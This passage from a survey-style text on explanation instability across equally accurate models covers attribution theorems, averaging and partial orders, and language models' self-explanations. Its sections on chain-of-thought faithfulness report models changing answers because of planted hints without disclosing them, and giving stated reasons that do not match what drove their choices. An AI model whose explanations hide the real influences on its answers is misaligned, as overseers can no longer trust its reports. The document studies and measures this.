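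Bensmail argues that the groups don't simply separate weak from strong regularization, because both contain models from almost the full range. This is puzzling because neighbors on the curve should have similar settings. With the data fixed, the same setting always gives the same model, and a slightly different setting gives a slightly different one.

The differences between models affected their predictions, whether or not the groups are distinct. In one split of the data, representative models from the two groups gave the same malignant tumor probabilities of 0.72 and 0.04 of being malignant. Bensmail also shows that the average of all the explanations lies away from the explanations of the actual models, and calls it a "ghost explanation." This can happen without distinct groups, since the average of points along a curve generally lies off the curve.

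Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues plotted the explanations of their equivalent text classifiers in two dimensions to look for groups, and saw no clear clusters. With only 100 models per text, they could have missed small groups. But if there are no groups, a court couldn't describe the models by listing a few typical explanations. Averaging over models, one of the proposed remedies, would always produce a single heat-map, but it might not match any model's explanation. For the article about the motion, an average would highlight both the punctuation and the political actors, even though none of the three models emphasized both.

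## The theorem that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete, and the remedies it leaves

Averaging is one way to get a single explanation from many equally good classifiers, but every way has a drawback. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this in *The Attribution Impossibility* for rankings of overall importance, which depend on the average size of a feature's score across many inputs.

Imagine a collection of film reviews in which the words "highly" and "recommended" nearly always occur together, so a classifier can learn the sentiment from either. Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of word $j$ in a trained classifier $f$. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that a ranking of the words could have:

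- It is faithful to $f$ if it puts word $j$ above word $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every classifier that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one word above the other in every pair, without ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this field. It only requires the ranking to follow the explainer's scores, whether or not those scores reflect how the classifier works.

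Now suppose that training can produce two equally good classifiers. A gives "highly" an importance of 0.5 and "recommended" 0.1, and B does the opposite. No ranking can then have all three properties:

1. A complete ranking must put one word above the other. Say it puts "highly" first.
2. If the ranking is stable, it also puts "highly" first for B.
3. But a ranking that is faithful to B must put "recommended" first, which is a contradiction. Starting with "recommended" leads to the same problem with A.

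Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof assumes only that classifiers like A and B exist for each group of correlated features. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that it is very simple. Nearly all of the content is in the assumption, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often equally good models disagree in this way.

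### When equally good models disagree

If swapping "highly" and "recommended" throughout the data would make no statistical difference, a classifier with the two words' roles swapped is exactly as accurate as the original. Training with no built-in preference between the words will then produce classifiers that rely more on "highly" half the time and more on "recommended" the other half. Any fixed ranking of the two words, such as alphabetical order, is therefore wrong for half of the classifiers.

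According to the paper's abstract, ranking any correlated pair of features is a coin flip, but its experiments show that this holds only when the features are also about equally important. Many of the experiments use XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 such models on the breast tumor data that Bensmail also used. One measurement of perimeter and one of area had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48 percent, meaning that 48 percent of the models put them in the less common order. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 percent, because one feature was clearly more important. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

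Part of the instability in the tumor data came from testing each model on different cases. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 had flip rates above 10 percent, and that number fell to 102 when all models used the same test cases.

A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), traces the problem in boosted trees to the order of training. The first tree to use one of two correlated features removes much of the signal they share, which gives that feature a slight advantage in later trees, and the advantage accumulates. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a formula for the resulting imbalance, $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the favored feature appears in the trees 5.3 times as often as the other. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the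 trees, so the formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Changing the explainer doesn't remove the instability. In the tumor data, permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, had flip rates above 10 percent for 91 percent of the pairs, compared with 41 percent for SHAP.

### From overall importance to a single text

The proof also works for a single review if $\phi_j(f)$ is a word's score in that review. It needs only two classifiers that rank the review's words differently, and the retrained copies of the French news classifier often produced different rankings.

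Caraker and colleagues also argue that rankings for single inputs are, on average, at least as unstable as overall rankings. They reason that averaging over inputs reduces noise without changing the gap between two features. But averaging can also shrink the gap. Suppose "superb" and "dreadful" are equally important overall and never occur in the same review. Their overall order is random, yet in any review that contains one of them, that word matters more than the absent one. The argument is more convincing for words like "highly" and "recommended," which occur together.

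Their experiments on text fit the theorem only loosely. In one, they trained 50 boosted models on word frequencies in posts from online discussion groups. The top word was unstable for 60 percent of the documents, and the top three words for 91 percent. Yet only two pairs of words had overall flip rates above 10 percent, and the highest was 18.6 percent, for "eternal" and "hell." Most words in these posts are almost uncorrelated, so explanations of single texts can evidently be unstable without the strong correlations the theorem is about. Redundancy within a text may be enough to cause this, as with "superb" and "gorgeous" in the film review.

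The other experiment ranked words by how much attention they received in DistilBERT, trained with five seeds on 2,000 short film-review sentences. The order was unstable for 14.5 percent of neighboring token pairs, including "not" and "bad," which had a flip rate of 40 percent. When the researchers added random noise to the attention weights, the figure was 88 percent, but ordinary retraining doesn't change a network in that way. They present these results as suggestive, not as an extension of the theorem.

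### What the survey of 77 datasets measured

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets, or 68 percent, at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10 percent. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

The 68 percent figure counts a dataset as unstable if three of the 20 models disagree with the rest about any one pair of features, even two minor ones. Datasets with more features have more pairs, so they are more likely to count as unstable. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of datasets, although the paper's introduction suggests it does.

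The researchers consider 68 percent a conservative figure because 20 models often fail to reveal an unstable pair. The survey would detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10 percent only 32 percent of the time. But the survey can also overcount unstable pairs, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 68 percent. The researchers calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of looking unstable. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks unstable is $1 - 0.925^{20}$, or about 79 percent.

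### Testing whether a pair is reliable

To find out whether the order of two features is reliable, Caraker and colleagues propose training several models and calculating the difference between the two importances in each. If $\bar{D}$ is the average difference, $s$ its standard deviation and $M$ the number of models, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

They treat the order as unreliable if $Z$ is below 1.96. Suppose that in five classifiers, the importance of "highly" minus that of "recommended" is 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so $Z$ is about 0.77 and the order is unreliable.

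A pair that passes this test can still be unreliable. Under the paper's formula, the flip rate is about $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The rate is 19 percent for a pair that just passes with five models and 35 percent for one that just passes with 25. Training more models makes it easier to tell which word is more important on average, but doesn't make any one model more likely to agree with the average. In the tumor data, all 47 pairs that the test flagged were unstable, but it missed most of the roughly 170 unstable pairs.

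The ratio $|\bar{D}|/s$ is a better guide to how reliable a single model's ranking is, because it doesn't grow with the number of models. Across six datasets, all 228 pairs with a ratio above 1.96 had flip rates below 5 percent.

### Averaging over retrained models

Someone who gives up completeness can average the scores over many models and report ties. These are the invented scores from the previous section, with their average:

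| | superb | gorgeous | happily | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

"Superb" and "gorgeous" tie for first place, although none of the three models gives them equal scores. Real averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst also needs a rule for when a difference is small enough to count as a tie.

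Caraker and colleagues call their method DASH. The full version in the companion paper has four main steps:

1. Train 200 boosted models with random settings, and let each tree use only 10 to 50 percent of the features.
2. Discard models that are clearly less accurate than the best one.
3. Choose up to 30 of the remaining models that differ as much as possible in the features they use.
4. Average their Shapley values.

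Retraining with different seeds and averaging can work about as well as DASH. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, both methods had a stability of about 0.98, where 1 means repeated runs give identical rankings. The usual practice of explaining the single best model scored 0.96. The differences were much larger on the tumor data, with 0.93 for DASH, 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.38 for the single best model.

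The number of models needed depends on the pair. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation between models, a flip rate of 5 percent between repeated averages requires about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With the estimates for "highly" and "recommended," 0.1 and 0.29, this is about 23 models. If the words are exactly equally important, no number of models is enough, because the two averages will differ only by noise. Their order will be random unless the analyst declares a tie.

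The paper recommends at least 25 models and says this reduces the flip rate below 1 percent. But in another of its simulations, flip rates with 25 models were 3 to 4 percent, compared with 16 to 19 percent for single models. For the perimeter and area measurements in the tumor data, the rate was still 29.8 percent, and the formula suggests about 120 models would be needed. The paper also reports a rate of zero for averages of 50 models, but there were only 50 models to choose from, so every average was the same.

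For groups of correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total importance and describing its members as interchangeable. This works well for "highly recommended", which most readers would treat as one phrase.

### An average may describe no model in use

Caraker and colleagues accept that an average describes a type of model rather than any particular one. For debugging, they recommend explaining the individual model and including a warning about unstable pairs.

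They nevertheless recommend averages for telling people why a lender rejected them. In a simulation with 25 equally trained models, the main reason given to 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which model was used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable main reason. But only one model rejected each applicant. If that model relied on debt and ignored income, it would be wrong to tell the applicant that both counted against them. An applicant who then found a better-paid job might be rejected again because of the debt.

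A lender could avoid this by letting the models decide together. If the lender averages the outputs of several models, the Shapley values of the combined model are the averages of the individual models' values, so the average explanation describes the model in use. This works for the signed scores of a single prediction, but not for overall importance, which ignores signs. If a word scores +0.4 in one model and −0.4 in another, its average importance is 0.4, but its score in the combined model is 0.

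The models also have to be trained independently. A single XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees, roughly as many as in all the DASH models together, had the least stable explanations of any method in the companion paper. Each tree builds on the earlier ones, so an accidental early choice affects the rest. For text, the main obstacle is the expense of running 25 language models for every prediction.

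### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give up completeness more cautiously. They choose how much error a good model may have. For each prediction, they discard features that contribute positively in some good models and negatively in others. They then rank one feature above another only if it ranks higher in every good model. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features are unranked.

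In the table above, all three models rank "gorgeous" above "happily," so the partial order does too. It doesn't compare "superb" with either word, because model 3 ranks it below both. The average puts "superb" above "happily," which hides the fact that model 3 ranks them the other way. Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking in their partial order also holds in the average, so their method only removes claims from the average ranking.

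They illustrate the benefit with five neural networks trained on simulated data in which two features play identical roles. Four networks ranked feature 2 above feature 1, and the average scores, 4.65 and 3.90, gave the same order. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five. The partial order correctly left the two features unranked relative to each other and put both above a third.

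If every model must agree, a single model among 1,000 can block a claim, which may seem too strict. Majority voting avoids this but can produce circular rankings. Suppose one model ranks the words "superb," "gorgeous," "happily," another ranks them "gorgeous," "happily," "superb," and a third ranks them "happily," "superb," "gorgeous." Two of the three put "superb" above "gorgeous," two put "gorgeous" above "happily," and two put "happily" above "superb."

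A partial order also avoids the problem of describing no model in use. If the model in use is one of the good models, every claim in the partial order is true of its scores. But the partial order may leave out the claims that matter. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with a 54-year-old white defendant who had a lower score. Age mattered most in all the good models. Race contributed to the difference in scores in the best-fitting model but had the opposite effect in others whose loss was at most 2 percent higher, so the partial order left race out. This variation between models is a good reason not to conclude from one imitation that COMPAS discriminates, but it doesn't rule out discrimination, since the real tool may work like the models in which race counted against the defendant.

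Accepting less accurate models makes the method's remaining claims safer but leaves fewer of them. On census data about income, Laberge and colleagues accepted models with an error rate about 3 percentage points above the best, and kept 54 percent of the claims a single model would have given.

They can check all the good models only for a few simple types, such as linear models and random forests. For neural networks, they suggest training a small number of deliberately diverse ones. If all of these agree on a comparison, that would be weaker evidence, because the sample may be missing a network that disagrees.

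### Explaining one model and accepting instability

Someone who, like the newspaper editor, asks about a particular model can give up stability instead. The explanation must still be right about that model, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this because it takes the scores as given.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether differences between explanations correspond to differences between models. If two equally good models have different top features, each should react more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. With SHAP, this failed in 76 percent of such cases for models of house prices and 66 percent for models of wine quality, about as often as expected from random scores. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of the differences came from the explainer.

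The evidence is limited, since SHAP gave different top features in only 10 to 12 percent of comparisons. The test also changed one feature at a time, whereas Shapley values include the effects of combinations, so an explanation that fails the test isn't necessarily unfaithful. But if Spieker and colleagues are right, accepting instability sometimes means accepting the explainer's errors, which averaging might have reduced.

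### Building models that people can understand

Rudin, a prominent advocate of interpretable models, would rather avoid black boxes when a decision has serious consequences. People can read a sufficiently simple model directly, so they don't need a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. Rudin also sees the Rashomon effect as an opportunity, because if a great many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple.

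This addresses faithfulness, but not the choice between models. Breiman's three regression equations are all easy to read, but they still differ in which variables matter. Simplicity can even make such differences larger. Lasso, a popular method for fitting linear models with few variables, tends to keep one of several highly correlated features and drop the others. It might assign all the importance to "highly" and none to "recommended", and a slightly different sample of reviews could reverse this.

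Simple models may also be too weak for language. The logistic regression on 19 features of style was much less accurate than CamemBERT at recognizing opinion articles. More generally, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an AI system that performs well enough can't have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation here is one that describes all of the system's behavior and distinguishes it from every other system. A short, accurate explanation of one prediction is still possible.

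*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attempts a compromise. The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, so that parts of its calculation are interpretable by design. Its developers compiled more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or a formal tone, and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the output, the model passes its internal state through a layer of concepts. The score $\ell_y$ for a possible next token $y$ is then exactly

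$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. With invented numbers, a score of 2.0 might consist of 1.2 from "praise," 0.3 from "film music" and 0.5 from the remainder.

The sum is exact, but it explains only the last step, not how the rest of the network determined that "praise" was present. A concept's name can be incomplete, as when the part of the model labeled "sports" also contains information about gender. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

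Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison mixes the effects of interpretability and less training. Training models of various sizes with and without the concept layer gives a better indication. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation.

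Training also settles some of the choices that make explainers disagree. The model learns from texts with masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its importance no longer produces an unfamiliar kind of input, the problem Hase and colleagues identified. But the result is a leave-one-out score, so if either "highly" or "recommended" is enough on its own for the prediction, both could score close to zero.

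Fixing the list of concepts still doesn't determine which ones a model relies on. A model from one training run could attribute a positive review mainly to "praise" and a model from another run mainly to "film music," and in both cases the concepts' contributions would add up exactly to the prediction.

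## Language models that explain their own answers in words

Anyone can ask an ordinary language model to label a film review and then explain the label in a sentence. This requires no separate explainer and no access to the model's internals. The model writes the explanation as it writes any other text. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in the sentence can lead to a different reason, so the same model can give several explanations for the same label on the same review.

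Here is an illustration with invented output. Suppose a model labels "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" positive three times in a row and gives these explanations:

1. The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot.
2. Superb performances matter more than a slow story.
3. The review ends on a favorable note, after the "but."

The first two explanations give the same reason in different words, while the third gives a different reason. These two reasons lead to different predictions for the review "The acting is superb, but the plot drags." The model should also call this review positive if it gives the acting more weight than the plot, but negative if it relies on how the review ends.

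A model's explanation also depends on what kind one asks for. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a review that calls a product expensive but useful and of high quality. A model can explain its prediction by weighing these points step by step, listing the most important words, or describing a changed review that would have led to another prediction. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asked ChatGPT to score the importance of each word in texts whose sentiment it had judged. ChatGPT's scores did about as well on tests of faithfulness as those from traditional explainers, but the scores themselves differed greatly.

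### Different words or different reasons?

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations change when someone repeats a query. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families had to match clients with financial advisors or rate the risk of prompts sent to a chatbot, and list the three factors that had influenced them most. When the models could describe the factors in their own words, the text across the three positions changed 93 percent of the time in the advisor task and 86 percent in the prompt task. When they had to choose from a fixed list of names, it changed 24 percent of the time in both tasks.

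Most of the apparent instability therefore probably came from differences in wording. The 24 percent is still not an exact measure of how often the reasons changed. If the first and second factors trade places, two of the three positions change even though the model has named the same factors. A change can also go unnoticed with a fixed list, because two different reasons may fall under one name.

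The study set the models' temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. In theory, the output should be identical every time. But according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), commercial services seldom guarantee repeatable runs, and the same model can follow different reasoning paths on the same task.

*EVADE* (2025) also suggests that wording varies more than reasons do. It compares language models' explanations with those of the four annotators in VariErr. For most of the models, one model's explanations shared fewer words with each other than the annotators' did, but were more similar in sentence structure and meaning. Ten explanations from one model may therefore contain far fewer than ten different reasons.

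Different models can justify similar judgments differently. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models' justifications for their sentiment scores of the same texts and found an average similarity of 0.69 across models, where 1 would mean that the justifications' numerical representations point in the same direction. No similarity value marks the point where two reasons become different, so it is more informative to ask what each justification implies about a related text.

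### Contradictory explanations

Researchers noticed that a model's explanations could contradict each other before chatbots became popular. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, studied a network that judged whether one sentence followed from another. It first wrote an explanation in the style of human annotators, and a second component then chose the label from the explanation alone. They searched for contradictions in three steps:

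1. Turn one of the network's explanations into its opposite, by deleting "not" or by using a sentence pattern typical of another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
2. Give this to another network, trained to work backward from an explanation to a statement that could have produced it.
3. Run the original network on that statement and check whether it writes exactly the contradictory explanation.

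One text described a man snowboarding in midair. The network predicted that "A guy is outside in the snow" followed from this, and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It then predicted that "The guy is outside" contradicted the text, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The automatic search started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 by hand and estimated that about 443 of the 540 involved realistic statements. They found no contradictions in three manual searches, so ordinary users might rarely have noticed the problem. But the automatic search missed any contradiction that didn't match its target word for word.

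A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Suppose a network explains one answer about a photograph by the presence of a dog, and another by the absence of one. It may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, even though the process was faulty. In the snowboarding example, the component that chose the label received only the explanation as input, so the label did depend on the false claim.

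### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

Explanations can also omit the real reason without contradicting anything. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) adds that the models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined.

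In a now-standard test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Chen, Benton and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young then tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. These models mentioned the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time.

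How often models appear to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on which text one examines. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this gap to mean that models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress that acknowledgment. But a keyword can also match a passage that mentions the hint without admitting that it had any effect. The overall rate also varied by as much as 12.9 percentage points across three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases.

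Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests using planted hints work only on models that the hints can mislead, and such models are becoming less common as models improve. A model that ignores every planted hint could still misreport why it called a film review positive.

### Checking an explanation against related questions

A more general test uses the explanation to predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model answers that sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly," and then answers that penguins can't. Both answers are correct, but anyone who believed the explanation would have expected the opposite answer about penguins. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, measure how often this happens:

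1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-4 writes related questions.
3. Another language model, standing in for a human reader, works out from the explanation what the first model should answer to each.
4. The researchers compare these expected answers with the actual ones.

If $e_j$ is the expected answer to related question $j$, $a_j$ is the actual answer, and there are $n$ questions, then

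$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of questions for which } a_j = e_j}{n}.$$

A model that gives the expected answer to three of four related questions has a consistency of 0.75.

To check that the measure didn't depend much on arbitrary choices, Chen and colleagues varied the format of the explanations and how they generated questions. Average consistency stayed between 82.9 and 88.8 percent. Consistency also had no significant correlation with the length of the explanations, so a model can't raise its score just by writing more or less.

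### Training a model to follow its explanations

Chen and colleagues used the same idea to create training data. They started with questions and explanations. For each explanation, they had GPT-4 write ten yes-or-no questions answerable from it. Claude 2 then answered these new questions consistently with the explanation, or replied "unknown" if the explanation didn't determine the answer. They used two models because language models tend to favor their own output.

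The instructions required Claude 2 to follow the original explanation even if it was wrong. In one example in the prompt, the explanation is that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. Pigs are omnivores, so under these instructions the correct response to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" is yes.

They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on data from four sets of questions, three of them medical. They also tested it on seven datasets that it had not seen in this training, with both related questions and paraphrases of the original ones. These are the averages in percent:

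| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on related questions, four training datasets | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Consistency on related questions, seven unseen datasets | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Consistency on rephrased questions, seven unseen datasets | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| Accuracy, four training datasets | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Accuracy, seven unseen datasets | 66.5 | 68.8 |

The paper reports these consistency gains as 10.0 percent on the training datasets and 4.5 percent on the unseen ones. Both figures are relative to the starting values. The absolute increases are about 6.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

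Consistency fell from 73.9 to 72.3 percent on rephrased questions from BoolQ, a general-knowledge dataset, although the paper says it rose on every dataset and for both types of question. Two other datasets improved by 0.2 points or less on rephrased questions, and a single medical dataset accounts for about half of the total gain. The improvement on related questions is more convincing because it is similar across all seven unseen datasets.

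Accuracy also rose on average, although it fell on three of the unseen datasets. When Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 itself to generate the training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4 percent but accuracy fell by 5.4 percent. Some of the accuracy gains in the main experiment may therefore have come from information supplied by GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Training can increase consistency by changing the model's explanation or by changing its answers to related questions, and the paper gives an example of each. When asked whether *The Flash* would get a fourth season, the original model gave the sweeping explanation that TV shows are typically canceled after three seasons. This explanation had a consistency of 0, and training replaced it with a more precise one. In the other example, the question was whether one Marvel film came out after another. The model gave the same two release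 years before and after training, but consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to the related questions changed.

In the second case, the model learned to behave as its explanation implied, which helps anyone who needs to predict its answers. But this doesn't show that the explanation faithfully described why the model gave its original answer. Training on the chopsticks example could also make a model consistent by teaching it a wrong answer about pigs.

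### Training explanations to fit the answers

The newer method of Hase and Potts takes the opposite approach and aims for explanations that reveal what influenced an answer, whether or not the influence was a good one. In one version, they add a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to a question. They compare the model's answers with and without the cue, and give its chain of thought to a second model, which has to predict the first model's answer without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. If the reasoning is misleading, the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. To keep the answers from changing, the training data also includes many of the first model's original answers to the questions without cues.

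The tests used gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Training improved results by about 35 points on a measure that balances how well a monitor detects the cue's influence with how well it avoids false alarms. Training did not help with cues against an answer rather than for one.

In the other version, a language model wrote varied questions related to the original, with no planted cue. Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. These questions were harder than usual, because Hase and Potts chose ones where the two models disagreed about the correct answer. Still, it seems much easier to teach a model to admit that it followed a professor's suggestion than to teach it to give generally informative reasons.

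### How much does the explanation add?

A reader can often guess a model's next answer without any explanation. If a model has just called a film review positive, it will probably do the same for a very similar one. High consistency may therefore show only that the questions were easy to predict. Mayne and colleagues correct for this by making the predictions twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If the accuracies are $A_0$ and $A_1$, their measure is

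$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent closes 30 percent of the gap to perfect prediction (9 of 30 percentage points).

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the pairs came from tables of real data, such as patients' records, converted into short descriptions. Five other language models made the predictions. The explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap, depending on the model.

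Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the same principle still implied continuing, but the model chose to swerve, so the sex of the pedestrians evidently made the difference.

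Some unpredictability comes from random sampling, since even a perfect explanation can't fully predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by running two of the models repeatedly. An ideal predictor could have closed 78 percent of the gap for one model and 91 percent for the other, but the explanations closed only about 35 percent for each, so randomness explains only a minority of the shortfall.

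To test whether models have special knowledge of their own reasons, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. With this change, the share of the gap closed fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent.

Mayne and colleagues see the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. The advantage is consistent across all five model families, but it is small. Explanations from other models were 88 to 95 percent as useful. Another capable model could apparently supply most of the information that made the explanations predictive, perhaps because the models weigh the same features in similar ways.

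### Consistent but unfaithful

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes predictability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions. How much a correct prediction reveals depends on the question. Suppose a model labels reviews positive because they contain the word "score", but always explains that the reviewer praised the music. If these two rules give the same label for nine out of ten related reviews, the model's consistency is 0.9, even though it never uses the reason it gives. Only a review on which the rules disagree, such as "The score is dreadful" or "The soundtrack is gorgeous", reveals the problem.

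A faithful explanation can also be inconsistent with later answers. If a model bases its answer on the comments about acting in one review and on the final clause in the next, it can report its reason correctly both times. Someone who used the first explanation to predict the model's second answer would be wrong.

To test for faithfulness, researchers need inputs on which the stated reason and competing reasons lead to different answers. Pawar and colleagues create these inputs by changing one factor at a time. A factor's necessity score is the share of runs in which changing it changes the answer. Its sufficiency score is the share in which the answer stays the same when the model is given only that factor. They calculated these scores for eight models or settings and compared them with the three factors each had cited.

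The order of the cited factors agreed only partly with their measured influence. For advisor recommendations, the average rank correlation was about 0.35 on both the necessity and sufficiency tests. For risk ratings, it was 0.43 on necessity and 0.58 on sufficiency. In 58 percent of the advisor recommendations, at least one uncited factor scored higher than the lowest-scoring cited factor. This would happen 99.9 percent of the time if models cited three of the 18 factors at random and no scores were tied.

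The reason a model cites most often may not be the one that most influences its answer. In the risk ratings, models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the ratings more. If the models cited the same factor every time, their explanations would look very stable, but this mismatch would remain.

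The scores are fairly rough, since each is based on three runs, and the necessity score also counts changes that would have happened without any intervention. The necessity test can also miss a true reason when cues are redundant, unless one changes them together.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the edit. They asked it to make the smallest change to a film review that would reverse the label it gave, then had it classify the edited review. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are older than those in the previous experiment. Across film reviews and a second task, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

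Asking the models to identify the reasons for their label before editing made the edits smaller and more likely to fall on words that human annotators had marked, but less likely to reverse the label. By these measures, the explanations became more plausible but less faithful. Even a successful edit shows only that the change was enough to reverse the label, and several different edits can often do this.

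### Giving one model's explanation to another

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, test whether an explanation leads other models to the same answer. They take one model's chain of thought, delete any statement of the answer, and insert it where another model would normally write its own. In tests with 100 medical calculations and five models, pairs of models agreed on as much as 66 percent of answers, up from a baseline of 25 percent.

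Many of these shared answers were wrong. Average accuracy was at most 40 percent with any of the shared explanations, so two models could have agreed on the correct answer at most 40 percent of the time on average. When agreement was 66 percent, at least 26 percentage points must have come from identical mistakes. A poor explanation could also mislead a better model. GPT-OSS-20B got 43 percent of the calculations right with its own reasoning, but only 24 percent with the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

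Several models working together produced the most effective explanations. Two models proposed short sentences, a third picked the one it assigned the highest probability, and they repeated this until the explanation was complete. The result can explain the medical problem well, but it doesn't describe how any one model solved it.

Pal and colleagues distinguish this kind of agreement from faithfulness. The explanation "The acting is superb" would lead almost any model to call a review positive, even if the model that wrote the explanation had relied on the word "score." In a small study, 15 researchers gave better ratings to explanations that produced more agreement between models. The study covered only four sources of explanations, but its result fits the idea that such agreement is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

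### Using a whole set of explanations

Instead of looking for the best explanation, one could collect many good ones. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, calls such a collection a Rashomon Explanation. It builds on the Rashomon set of models whose expected error is at most a small amount $\theta$ above the minimum. If $E$ is an explanation and $f_E$ is the model that makes predictions with its help, the Rashomon Explanation is the set

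$$\{E : d(E, E_S) \le \theta \ \text{ and } \ f_E \in R_{\text{set}}(F, \theta)\}.$$

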